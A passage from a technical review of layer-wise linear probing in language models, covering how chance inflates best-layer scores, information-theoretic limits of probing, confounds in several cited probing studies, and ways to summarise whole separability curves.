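|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 78.3% | 85.0% | 6.7 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 80.4% | 86.0% | 5.6 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 82.5% | 86.9% | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 83.8% | 87.7% | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 86.5% | 89.3% | 2.8 |

The average includes the earliest layers, where probes usually do worst, so probes on most layers of the largest model must do nearly as well as on its best layer. Within both families, the difference shrinks as the models grow, much as the gap between the last layer and the best one did in Wu and Wei's sweep. The difference also varies with the concept being probed. It was 11.2 points for the smallest Qwen model on a set of true and false factual statements, but only 1.4 points for the largest Llama on film-review sentences with positive or negative sentiment.

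Accuracy on the training texts cannot break a tie between layers. Gao and colleagues note that the two classes are often nearly linearly separable in the training data, which is almost inevitable with few texts and long vectors. In d dimensions, a hyperplane can divide up to d + 1 points into any two groups, barring special arrangements such as three points on a line. Aiersilan trained each probe on 280 items, and Llama's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe could fit those items perfectly at practically any layer, even with random labels.

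Logistic regression also has no finite solution when a hyperplane separates the classes, because scaling up the weights always reduces the training loss. A penalty on large weights prevents this, but its strength can affect accuracy more than the choice of layer does. On a hate-speech dataset with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, tuning the penalty raised accuracy at the chosen layer from 72.6% to 79.0%, while the difference between the average layer and the chosen one was 1.6 points. A sweep with one fixed penalty may therefore favour the layer that suits that penalty. Gao and colleagues reduce this risk by rescaling the activations and tuning the penalty at every layer.

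Batra and colleagues describe plateaus by finding the earliest layer that scores within 0.01 of the best one. On single-text classification with mean pooling, the best layer was in the first third of the model in 61% of curves, but the earliest layer within 0.01 of it was in the first third in 83%. In about a fifth of the curves, the score came that close to its peak in the first third but peaked later. For similarity ratings in models trained to fill in masked words, the score came that close in the first third in only 3% of curves, so the plateau starts much later.

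A flat curve can also mean that the probed representation holds little useful information at any layer. Batra and colleagues highlight decoder models on multiple-choice questions, where an early layer came within 0.01 of the best in all 24 curves. But these curves use the opening token. If that is the first position in the text, a decoder's representation of it contains no information from the words that follow, so no layer could do much better than another. With the last token, whose representation can draw on the whole question, 54% of the curves had a near-best layer in the first third.

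### How chance picks a layer

Suppose that ten layers form a perfect plateau, with probes that would each get 90% of all possible texts right. A researcher tests them on 400 items. The standard error of each accuracy is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 400) = 0.015

The ten measured scores will therefore scatter around 0.90, and the researcher reports the highest. If the errors were independent and roughly normal, the highest of ten would on average lie 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

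0.90 + 1.54 × 0.015 = 0.923

The reported accuracy is 2.3 percentage points too high, and the chosen layer is one of ten equally good ones. Sweeping more layers increases the overestimate. With 30 equally good layers, the factor rises from 1.54 to 2.04 and the expected score rises to 0.931.

In practice, errors are correlated across layers because all the probes are scored on the same test items. An unusually easy test set raises all ten scores together. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, so their probes tend to fail on the same texts. If the errors of every pair of layers have correlation r, the average excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.8, the expected highest score is 0.910 instead of 0.923.

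Correlation between the layers' scores reduces the inflation of the highest score, but it does not help the researcher choose a layer. If the ten layers are equally good and all pairs are equally correlated, each layer still has a one in ten chance of scoring highest.

Small real differences are easy to miss too. Suppose layer B has a true accuracy of 0.91 and layer A has 0.90, with only B's probe right on 3% of texts and only A's right on 2%. In a test set of 400 items, those percentages correspond to about 12 texts and 8 texts. By chance, A will score higher than B in roughly one such test set in six. Making the expected difference twice its standard error would require about 2,000 items. Many probing studies report which of two such layers is better, though few need that result.

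### Remedies

Choosing the layer on separate validation texts removes the inflation from the score. Gao and colleagues do this on five random splits of the data and average the five test scores. This average estimates how well the whole procedure works, even if the layer chosen varies between splits, but it does not make the layer number more certain. Listing the five chosen layers would show how far they vary and would require no further experiments.

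The bootstrap gives a fuller picture of that variation:

1. Draw 400 items at random from the 400 test items, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the score of every layer on this new set. All layers must use the same draw, so that their shared errors stay shared.
3. Note which layer wins.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more and report how often each layer won.

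A layer that scores highest in 95% of the draws is much better supported as the peak than one that does so in 20%. This version needs no new training, but it doesn't account for the effect of the training texts. Accounting for that requires redrawing the training set and refitting every probe. Gao and colleagues did something similar to test the direction a probe finds. They removed a random fifth of the training and validation texts and refitted the probes, repeating this 20 times at each layer. The same runs could also be used to record the best layer. The bootstrap is somewhat overconfident on a plateau because it starts from the observed scores, so a layer that was lucky in the original test has an advantage in every draw.

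A simpler remedy is to report every layer within one standard error of the best. In the example with 400 items and a top score of 0.923, the list would include all layers scoring 0.908 or above. If the errors were independent, it would typically include only three or four of the ten equal layers, so it can be too short. With a correlation of 0.8, it would include seven or eight, because the scores lie closer together. A fixed margin such as the 0.01 used by Batra and colleagues is easier to apply, but its size in standard errors depends on the number of test items. At 90% accuracy, it is two thirds of a standard error with 400 items and more than three standard errors with 10,000.

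Such a list may also contain two separate groups of layers, since a curve can have more than one peak, as Henry often finds. Reporting only the lowest and highest layers would then hide the dip between the groups.

Researchers can also choose the layer without labels, so that luck in the test scores cannot influence the choice. Batra and colleagues propose an index that favours layers whose activations spread over many directions without a few dominating, with a slight preference for layers about four fifths of the way up. On 383 combinations of encoder and task, it picked the best layer 28.5% of the time and one of the best three 51.7% of the time. The layers it picked scored 1.2 points higher than the last layer on average, compared with 3.0 points higher for the best layers. For decoders, the gain was only 0.11 points, so the index offers little yet for the models that most recent probing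 studies examine.

All of these remedies deal with one dataset at a time. A researcher who read only the last token would not learn from them that mean pooling puts the peak near the bottom of the network, and one who used only the synthetic statements would not learn that Llama's best block on natural text is around 15. Finding this out requires a second sweep with other texts or another readout, which usually takes little extra work once the code exists. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is more useful to report "blocks 13 to 17 with a linear probe, on three sets of natural-language texts" than any one of the three numbers behind that range.

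## Does a high probe score show where the information is?

Suppose that probes for truthfulness do best at layer 18 of a model. "The information about truth is at layer 18" sounds like a summary of that result, but it can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The information is present at layer 18 | Some procedure, however complicated, can recover the label from the activations there |
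| A linear probe can read it at layer 18 | A linear probe scores well there on held-out texts |
| The model computes it at layer 18 | Layer 18 does the work itself and does not just pass on the work of earlier layers |
| Later layers use it from layer 18 | Changing the activations there in a targeted way changes the output as predicted |

A layer sweep tests only the second claim. The first is true of nearly every layer, so it gives no reason to prefer layer 18. The third and fourth can be false even if the probe at layer 18 is perfect, because earlier layers may have computed the information and later layers may not use it.

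### Total information never grows

In information theory, the mutual information between two variables is the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A label that is "yes" half the time and "no" otherwise has one bit of uncertainty, so activations can contain at most one bit of information about it.

Let A(ℓ) stand for all the vectors after layer ℓ, one for each token. The next layer computes A(ℓ+1) from A(ℓ) and its own fixed weights, with no other access to the text. By the data processing inequality, such a computation can lose information about a label Y but cannot add any:

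I(Y; text) ≥ I(Y; A(0)) ≥ I(Y; A(1)) ≥ … ≥ I(Y; A(L))

A plot of total information against depth can only stay level or fall. Separability curves often rise over many layers, so they must measure something other than total information. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion and a hex dump, the image file's raw bytes written out as characters. The hex dump contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

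In a language model, every layer probably contains the same amount of information about any given label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* proves that if no two texts produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about any label as the text does, because one could in principle recover the text from them. The paper assumes that each text's activations are unique, and *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for decoder-only transformers under mild conditions. If the weights start from random values and training takes a finite number of gradient steps, then with probability one, different prompts give different vectors at the last token.

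The proof assumes exact real numbers, which computers only approximate, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They counted two last-token vectors as a collision if they were within 0.000001 of each other, and found none at any layer in about 5 billion pairs of prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

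Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered the text itself. Their algorithm goes through the positions in order, runs the model on candidate tokens, and keeps the one whose vector matches the saved vector. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts from the activations of one layer, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. With a compressed Llama-3.1-8B, a ten-token prompt took about nine minutes. They conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery as having a single correct answer that is hard to compute efficiently.

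By this way of counting information, the sentence "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" already contains all the information about its own truth, because a procedure with a complete list of facts could look the answer up. The model's factual knowledge is in its weights, which are the same for every text, so applying that knowledge adds no information. But it does turn the sentence into a vector from which a far simpler procedure can tell whether the sentence is true. The fall in probe error that Wu and Wei found reflects that change.

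### One token's vector can gain information

The inequality holds for the full set of vectors, but most probes read only one of them. Attention brings in information from other tokens, so a single token's vector can contain more about the label than it did one layer earlier.

If every statement in a dataset ends with a full stop, the embedding of that full stop is the same for all statements and gives no information about which are true. One attention step is enough to change this. In the collision tests, the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts all differed after the first layer. So information about the whole text, in the strict sense, can reach the last token long before a linear probe can make much use of it.

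This exception also applies to mean pooling. If a model's embeddings do not encode position, their average depends on which words occur but not on their order. Attention can then add information about order to the individual vectors, and so to their average.

When the score for a single token rises with depth, a layer sweep cannot show whether information is arriving from other positions or information that was already there is getting easier to read.

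### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that does change with the form of the information. They start from a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor f takes an input x and assigns a probability to every possible label y. The uncertainty that remains is the smallest average penalty that any member of the family can achieve:

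H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(y | x)

H_V(Y) is the same minimum for predictors that receive no input. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

A balanced yes-or-no label has one bit of uncertainty. If the best linear probe is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.9, its average penalty is 0.47 bits, so the linearly usable information is 0.53 bits. If the probe can be any function, the measure becomes ordinary mutual information, which might be the full bit in this example.

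An encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, because anyone with unlimited computation could decrypt it. For a reader who cannot break the code, the usable information is close to zero until the message is decrypted. Xu and colleagues describe this increase in usable information as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more precisely that processing only makes existing information more usable and creates none, so the inequality still holds for total information.

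A layer sweep with linear probes roughly estimates how much linearly usable information each layer holds. For numerical labels, if the probes are linear functions with a fixed amount of normally distributed noise, usable information is exactly proportional to the best R² that linear regression can reach, which is the score Tikhomirova and Wulff plotted for word properties. The curve and its peak therefore depend on the family of probes as well as the layer. A more powerful family generally gives higher scores and a flatter curve, and with no limit on the family, the curve for the full set of vectors would be completely flat.

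### Is ease of reading worth measuring?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues against keeping probes simple. To estimate how much information a representation contains about a linguistic property, the best probe is the one that predicts the property most accurately, since a weaker probe only gives a looser lower bound. But the paper also proves that the activations contain the same amount of this information as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore measure something about language, such as how much context helps determine a word's part of speech, rather than anything about the model.

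The paper's own measurements are hard to explain without the idea of usability. In eleven languages, it compares BERT vectors, which depend on context, with fastText vectors, which are the same wherever a word occurs. Specifying a word's part of speech in English takes about 3.61 bits. A neural-network probe left 0.23 of those bits unexplained with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Turkish, it left 0.36 bits unexplained with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. Yet BERT's vectors cannot contain less information about part of speech than fastText's, since in principle they determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. The paper attributes the reversal to the difficulty of learning that mapping from limited data, and it recommends that future work define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

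That recommendation is also the best reply to the paper's objection. How easily a simple procedure can extract a label depends on how the model's activations are arranged, and that arrangement does vary from layer to layer. Ease of extraction matters to anyone who wants a monitor that takes little compute. It may also affect the model's own computation, because attention and the MLP both begin by multiplying the vector by a weight matrix. A property that a linear probe can read is therefore easily available to the next layer, whether or not that layer uses it.

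Using a simple probe is not enough by itself, however. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) shows that the simplest probes score lower on BERT's representations than on a one-hot encoding, which gives each word its own slot in a long vector and contains nothing about context. A word's identity is usually enough to determine its part of speech, and a one-hot encoding makes that identity as easy to read as possible. A sweep across layers with very simple probes could favour the embedding layer for the same reason.

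Pimentel and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against probe complexity for a range of probes. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, credits Voita and Titov with a similar idea, which is to measure the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message gets longer if the probe makes mistakes or is complicated. Either measure could be computed at every layer, and if probes of different complexity peaked at the same layer, that result would depend less on the choice of probe.

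### A label that a linear probe cannot read from the words

Leung (2026) uses a small test to show the difference between information being present and being readable, published on his personal site as *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*. He averaged the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model, over the tokens of each prompt and trained logistic-regression probes on the averages. Layer 0 is the embedding.

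His first concept was plain sentiment. He put positive and negative adjectives into fixed templates, trained the probe on 144 prompts, and tested it on 48 prompts with adjectives absent from the training set. Accuracy was 1.000 at layer 0 and stayed there through most of the model, dipping to about 0.96 to 0.98 in the deepest layers. By the usual rule, the best layer is 0, where the model has not yet computed anything. The new adjectives were still easy to classify because words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" already have similar embeddings.

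For the second concept, Leung combined sentiment with negation:

| | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | positive | negative |
| terrible | negative | positive |

This is an exclusive-or: the label is positive if the prompt has a positive adjective or a negation, but not both. He used 192 prompts for training and 64 for testing, with these results:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
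|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.000 |

After layer 8, accuracy stayed at the ceiling.

The words fix the label completely, so the information is there at layer 0. Anyone who knows which adjective occurs and whether "not" occurs can look the answer up in the first table. A linear probe on averaged embeddings cannot do this, because its decision depends on the sign of a sum to which each token makes its own separate contribution. Let a be the sum for a prompt with "wonderful", b the sum for the same prompt with "terrible", and n the amount that "not" adds. To get all four cases right, the probe needs

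a > 0, b < 0, a + n < 0 and b + n > 0.

Adding the first and last conditions gives a + b + n > 0, but adding the middle two gives a + b + n < 0, so no choice of weights can satisfy both. A linear rule could still get three of the four cases right, but on balanced data logistic regression minimizes its average penalty by giving both words zero weight, so it performs at chance.

Attention can bring information about "not" to the adjective's position, where the nonlinear MLP can respond to the combination of "not" and the adjective. If this produces a new direction in the residual stream for "negated positive adjective", a linear probe can then read the label from it.

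The rise from chance to near-perfect accuracy is far too large to be luck. The choice of layer 8 as the best layer is much less certain. Each test prompt changes accuracy by 0.016, so the probe got only one prompt wrong at layer 7 and two at layer 6. The drop from 0.64 to 0.56 at layer 3 is five prompts, which is within the sampling error. Most of the improvement came between layers 3 and 6.

Leung ran a control with shuffled labels on both concepts. On the second concept, the control probe stayed near chance at every layer. On plain sentiment, he reports a peak selectivity of 0.73 at layer 3, which implies that the control probe scored only about 0.27 there. Shuffled labels should give about 0.5, so the peak reflects one unlucky shuffle more than it reflects layer 3. Averaging over many shuffles would remove the problem.

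Leung calls the result "a readout, not a localisation". It shows the depth by which this probe can read the combined label, but not which attention heads or MLPs combine the words. Part of the rise may also not come from what Gemma has learned, because non-linear layers can make some exclusive-or labels linearly readable without any training, much as probe scores improved in Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network. Repeating the sweep on the same architecture with random weights would help test this.

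### Perfect separation by task format

In Leung's first experiment, the probe read the right concept, but at a layer that had done no work on it. A probe can also read something other than the intended concept. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, probed Qwen3-14B for three kinds of reasoning and took 250 questions for each from a different benchmark:

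- Deductive questions, which apply rules to reach a conclusion, came from LogiQA 2.0, with a passage and four options.
- Inductive questions, which generalise from observations, came from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with four options.
- Abductive questions, which look for the best explanation, came from αNLI, with two observations and two options.

Probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. Each benchmark supplied exactly one kind of reasoning, so a probe for the benchmark a question came from necessarily scored 100% too. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has separate internal modes for the three kinds of reasoning.

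Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the format from the activations. They fitted a regression that predicts each activation vector from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response, then subtracted that prediction. Probes on what was left scored about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. The paper concludes that the separation comes entirely from format.

Accuracy in this control would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent the kinds of reasoning separately. Each kind of reasoning corresponds to exactly one benchmark, so subtracting everything the benchmark label predicts also removes everything a linear probe could use to tell the kinds apart. The paper partly acknowledges this in its limitations section, which says that the regression may remove genuine signal and leaves a version without the benchmark label to future work.

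The other format checks are inconclusive. The probe was still nearly perfect with only the two four-option benchmarks, so the number of options cannot be the whole explanation. But those two benchmarks differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in the kind of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues also report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%. It should have scored about 66.7%, since the number of options identifies every αNLI question and leaves a 50% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, so something probably went wrong in that test.

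The experiment shows that 100% accuracy is not evidence of separate reasoning modes when the examples of each mode come from a different benchmark. It does not show whether the model has such modes. A better test would take all the kinds of reasoning from one source, with the same layout, topics and number of answer options.

A reader could not have detected this confound from the shape of the curve. Leung recommends a probe at layer 0 as a quick check, because a high score there means the label is already easy to read from the words. But Sahoo and colleagues probe the last token of the prompt, and their template ends in the same words for every question. The vector at layer 0 is therefore identical for all three benchmarks, and a probe on it can do no better than chance. The score may rise in later layers only because attention carries the format to the last position. With a last-token probe,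 the check at layer 0 should instead use the average embedding of the whole prompt.

### Selectivity and a second probe at every layer

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, ran Hewitt and Liang's memorisation check at every layer of 25 models, in six languages. They probed for two properties of a word in a sentence. The lexeme is its dictionary entry, which "walk" and "walked" share. The inflection is its grammatical form, which "walked" and "jumped" share. At each layer they trained a linear probe and a non-linear one, a small network with 64 hidden units, and compared their selectivity:

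gap(ℓ) = selectivity(ℓ) of the non-linear probe − selectivity(ℓ) of the linear probe

A positive gap suggests that the layer contains structure that only the non-linear probe can use. A negative gap suggests that the non-linear probe's extra flexibility mostly helps it memorise. Hewitt and Liang's figures for ELMo's first layer give a gap of −21.5 points. In Leung's exclusive-or task, the gap should be positive at layer 0, because a small network, unlike a linear probe, can combine two words.

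For inflection, the linear probes on English text scored about 0.9 to 1.0 at all depths, so a single best layer would hardly mean anything. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 across models and languages. For the lexeme, accuracy in English started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth. It fell most steeply in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25. Accuracy alone would put the best layer for the lexeme near the bottom of the network, but selectivity was close to zero at every depth, so the probes learned arbitrary labels about as well as real ones.

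Li and Subramani infer that the high early accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations, but the control is hard to interpret for lexemes. A word's written form nearly always determines its lexeme, so a probe that memorises every form will do well on both the real task and the control. We should therefore expect low selectivity even from a layer that encodes word identity perfectly. Training a probe on "walk" and "walks" and testing it on "walked" would better test whether a layer groups the forms of a word together.

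The vectors in deeper layers still determine the word, even though lexeme accuracy falls. In a model that processes text from left to right, the vector at any position is the last-token vector of the text so far, so the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues applies to it. Accuracy falls because less of the information is linearly usable. Li and Subramani describe lexical identity as increasingly non-linear with depth, but their non-linear probe was only slightly more accurate than the linear one at most depths, and the gap was negative in early, middle and late layers alike. The non-linear probe may have been too small to test their description, since it had to choose among a great many lexemes using 64 hidden units.

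The study also bears on where the model computes a property. For some models, Li and Subramani probed the output of attention separately from the residual stream. In the middle layers, lexeme accuracy was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 on the attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream. Earlier layers or the MLPs therefore probably added much of the lexeme information in the residual stream, but the comparison does not separate those two sources. Inflection was easy to predict from both, with accuracies of 0.7 to 1.0 on the attention outputs, but attention may only have copied what was already in the stream. Conditional probing is a better test of what attention adds, because it measures how much one set of activations adds to what another already provides.

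## What does the rest of the separability curve show?

A layer sweep gives every layer a score, and a best-layer report keeps only the highest. Very different curves can share the same best layer, as in this invented example of three concepts in a 24-layer model:

| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Concept B | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
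| Concept C | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The best layer is 20 for all three concepts, with an accuracy of 0.91. But a probe can read concept A at almost any layer. For concept B, probe accuracy is close to chance until after layer 12 and drops again before the output, so a monitor for it needs a carefully chosen layer. Concept C is readable in the early layers, becomes harder to read in the middle, and is then readable again later.

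The full curve shows where separability starts to rise, how steeply it rises, how long a plateau lasts, whether there are further peaks, and how far the score falls before the last layer. Researchers have tried to quantify several of these features, and each measure depends on its own methodological choices.

### Where the rise begins

Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, looked for the start of the plateau. They probed for the kind of thinking a question asks for, using Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme with six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Their 1,128 questions, 188 per level, came from students on computer science courses and from a collection of educational multiple-choice questions. They defined the onset as the first layer at which a linear probe reaches 90% accuracy,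 where guessing would give 16.7%:

| Model | Layers | Onset | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 | 4 | 13% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 11 | 32% |

After the onset, accuracy stayed roughly level. The best layer could fall almost anywhere on such a plateau, so the onset is more informative here. Raimondi and Gabbrielli infer that later layers preserve the distinction instead of computing it again. This is plausible because the residual stream accumulates updates, but later layers could also replace one cue with another that works equally well without changing the accuracy curve.

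They also measured the distance between the average activations of neighbouring levels. This distance kept growing after accuracy had levelled off, which they take as evidence that the levels continue to separate. However, these are raw distances, which can grow as the activation vectors get longer, even if the levels become no easier to tell apart.

The onset depends on the threshold, especially where the curve rises slowly. Gemma's accuracy at layer 5 must have been below 90%, since its onset is layer 11. Yet the study describes all four models as consistently accurate at layer 5, which it uses as a common reference layer. Gemma's accuracy may therefore have stayed just below 90% for several layers, in which case its late onset exaggerates its difference from the other models. With 1,128 questions, the standard error at 90% accuracy is about 0.9 percentage points, enough to move the onset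 by several layers on a slowly rising curve.

Some of the rise also comes from wording. Recall questions often contain "define" or "list", and creation questions often contain "design". A classifier given only weighted word counts reached 73%, and one given sentence embeddings reached 62%. Raimondi and Gabbrielli reasonably conclude that these simple features do not explain everything the probes read. The first layer whose probe clearly beats the text-only classifiers would be a useful second onset, because it would show where the model's processing begins to help.

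### How steep the rise is

A probe can do well at a layer that only retains what earlier layers wrote. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace which internal features contribute to a probe's score, and they want to start from the layer where the model is actively building the concept. They therefore choose the "belief point", the layer where the average score of positive examples rises most steeply, rather than simply the layer with the highest accuracy. The score is the projection onto the difference-of-means direction. They also require the layer's accuracy to be within a few percentage points of the peak.

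| Concept | Belief point in Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) | Belief point in Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) | Accuracy at that layer, Gemma | Accuracy at that layer, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 14 | 1 | 88.2% | 55.2% |
| Reasoning | 15 | 9 | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| Sentiment | 21 | 15 | 80.1% | 63.0% |
| Toxicity | 22 | 14 | 90.0% | 90.9% |

The argument against choosing the layer with the highest accuracy is sound, but choosing the layer with the steepest rise has similar problems. Even a nearly flat curve has a steepest rise. For truthfulness in Llama, the steepest rise is at layer 1, where the probe is barely better than guessing.

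The toxicity result is a more serious problem for the idea that the belief point marks where a concept forms. Palit and colleagues report that probes can read toxicity from early layers in both models, but the belief point in Gemma is layer 22 of 26. The average score of the toxic examples can rise late because activations get longer, or because toxic and harmless examples both move in the same direction. Neither change makes the two classes easier to separate. A better measure would be the difference between the two classes' average scores, divided by the spread within them.

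The same issue affects the study's most striking curve. The reasoning probe distinguishes simple trivia questions from questions that require combining facts, such as which earlier film about a young witch the director of *Spirited Away* made. In Gemma, the average score for the fact-combining questions fell below its starting value between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15. Palit and colleagues suggest that combining facts takes deeper processing and temporarily pushes the activations towards simple recall.

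A best-layer report would leave out this dip. But the curve shows one class's score relative to layer 0, so a value below zero does not mean that the probe performed worse than chance. At layer 15, the probe was 87.6% accurate on its validation data, yet all the prompts in a later experiment had negative scores, averaging −21.44. Palit and colleagues interpret the negative scores as a sign that the concept is weakly encoded for those prompts, but the scores may instead reflect an offset common to both classes, because the probe's cut-off is midway between the two class averages and need not be zero. A curve of accuracy or of the difference between the classes would show whether separability dips.

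### Cutting the curve into segments

Henry divides the whole curve into segments, one around each peak, and calls these segments concept allocation zones. He applied the method to 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters and to seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. He used 250 contrastive pairs for each concept and read the activation at the last token.

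He measures the separation at layer ℓ as

S(ℓ) = ‖mean of A − mean of B‖ / √(½ (tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B))

Σ_A and Σ_B are the covariance matrices of the two classes, and the trace, tr, sums the variance within a class over all directions. S(ℓ) stays the same if every activation doubles in length, which is an advantage over the raw distances in the Bloom's-taxonomy study.

S(ℓ) is only a rough measure of linear separability. Suppose that each activation has 4,096 numbers, which vary independently within a class with a standard deviation of 1. If the class averages are 10 apart, S is only 10/√4,096, or about 0.16. Yet a linear probe could separate the classes almost perfectly, because they are ten standard deviations apart along the line between their averages. If the spread then halved in every direction except along that line, S would roughly double without the probe's task getting any easier. A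 peak in S can therefore come from a change in variation unrelated to the concept.

The detector works as follows:

1. Compute S(ℓ) at every layer.
2. Find the local peaks that are at least two layers apart and have a prominence of at least 0.5% of the curve's highest value. The prominence of a peak is its height above the higher of the low points on either side.
3. Place a boundary at the lowest point between each pair of neighbouring peaks. The first segment starts at the first layer and the last segment ends at the last layer.
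4. Merge neighbouring segments if the valley between them is shallower than 3% of the curve's highest value.
5. Give each remaining segment a composite score.

The segments cover every layer by construction. If no peak is prominent enough, the detector still returns one segment around the highest point. For causation in GPT-2-XL, that segment contains all 48 layers. The useful information is therefore the number of segments, their boundaries and their scores, not whether a layer belongs to a zone.

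The composite score is

score = (prominence / average S) × (1 + C at the peak / average C) × √(width / N)

where width is the number of layers in the segment and N is the number in the model. C stands for coherence, the share of the variance in all the activations, from both classes together, that lies along the single direction in which they vary most. Henry points out that this direction may have little to do with the concept. He calls segments "major" if they score above 0.5, "strong" from 0.2 to 0.5, "moderate" from 0.05 to 0.2, and "gentle" below 0.05.

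His example of causation in OPT-2.7B, a 32-layer model, has three segments:

| Peak layer | Relative depth | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.04 | Gentle |
| 4 | 12% | 0.87 | Major |
| 23 | 72% | 0.30 | Strong |

The boundary between the second and third segments is about a quarter of the way through the model, near layer 8. This makes the second segment about 6 layers wide and the third about 24, which gives width factors of √(6/32) = 0.43 and √(24/32) = 0.87. Dividing the scores by these factors gives roughly 2.0 for the peak at layer 4 and 0.35 for the one at layer 23. The early peak scores almost six times as high on prominence and coherence, but the later segment's greater width raises its overall score.

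A best-layer report would give only the highest of the three peaks. The highest-scoring segment does not have to contain that peak, because the score combines prominence, coherence and width.

### How many peaks are there?

Henry found an average of 2.20 segments per concept per model. His companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), reports almost the same average, 2.21, for a larger set of concepts. The count is therefore not specific to the original seven concepts, but the second figure is not an independent check because both papers use the same detector.

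The number of segments depends on the detector's thresholds. With a prominence floor of 10%, each of the seven concepts in GPT-2-XL had one segment. With a floor of 0.5%, credibility, negation and temporal order each had two, which brought the total to ten.

If the merging rule measures a valley's depth from the lower of the two peaks beside it, it removes most peaks with a prominence between 0.5% and 3%. The effective threshold would then be closer to 3%, regardless of the prominence floor.

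The lowest thresholds are close to the sampling error. With 250 texts per class, the standard error of S is about 0.03 if a tenth of the within-class variance lies along the line between the class averages. For a curve that peaks at 1, that is six times the 0.5% floor. Neighbouring layers share much of this error, so it distorts the shape of the curve less than its height, but the floor alone still cannot rule out noise. Henry compared the weakest segments with shuffled data in only 5 of 28 base models. He defends the low floor mainly by citing the effects of intervening on these segments, but acknowledges that those tests are partly circular.

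The segment count also depends on the data. The first version of the paper reported 3.4 segments, and Henry attributes the fall to 2.20 to rebuilding the datasets. In GPT-2-XL, the rebuilt data removed a second region for causation near layer 13. Some double peaks in Qwen 2.5 models are much more secure, with reported valleys 26% to 36% deep, which would count under any threshold mentioned here. The depth of the valley is more useful than the segment count for judging whether a curve has two peaks.

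### Seven predictions

Henry published seven predictions on his website before running the full analysis, although he had already seen several peaks in some models. None was confirmed:

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Removing a concept's direction works best in the middle of a zone | Not supported |
| Concepts appear in a similar order in different models | Not supported |
| More abstract concepts have wider zones | Exploratory |
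| The decline after a zone depends on how similar the concept's words are in the output vocabulary | Not testable as stated |
| Directions in different models match best at corresponding depths | Deferred |
| Early peaks reflect individual words and later ones reflect combinations of words | Not supported |
| Architecture affects the number of peaks more than model size does | Indeterminate |

In his companion evaluation, with 17 concepts, he rates the first three as partially supported. The zones have therefore not yet led to a confirmed prediction about how models work, though this does not undermine the method as a way of describing curves.

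Summarising the curve can bring back the original problem of choosing one part of it, as the prediction about order shows. To rank the concepts by depth, Henry has to choose one segment for each. He compared each model's ranking with a consensus ranking, using a measure that is 1 for identical order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for reversed order. For the same models and curves, the median was 0.05 when he used the segment with the highest composite score and 0.43 when he used the one with the tallest peak. Tikhomirova and Wulff's centre of mass avoids this choice because it uses the whole curve.

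### The fall before the output

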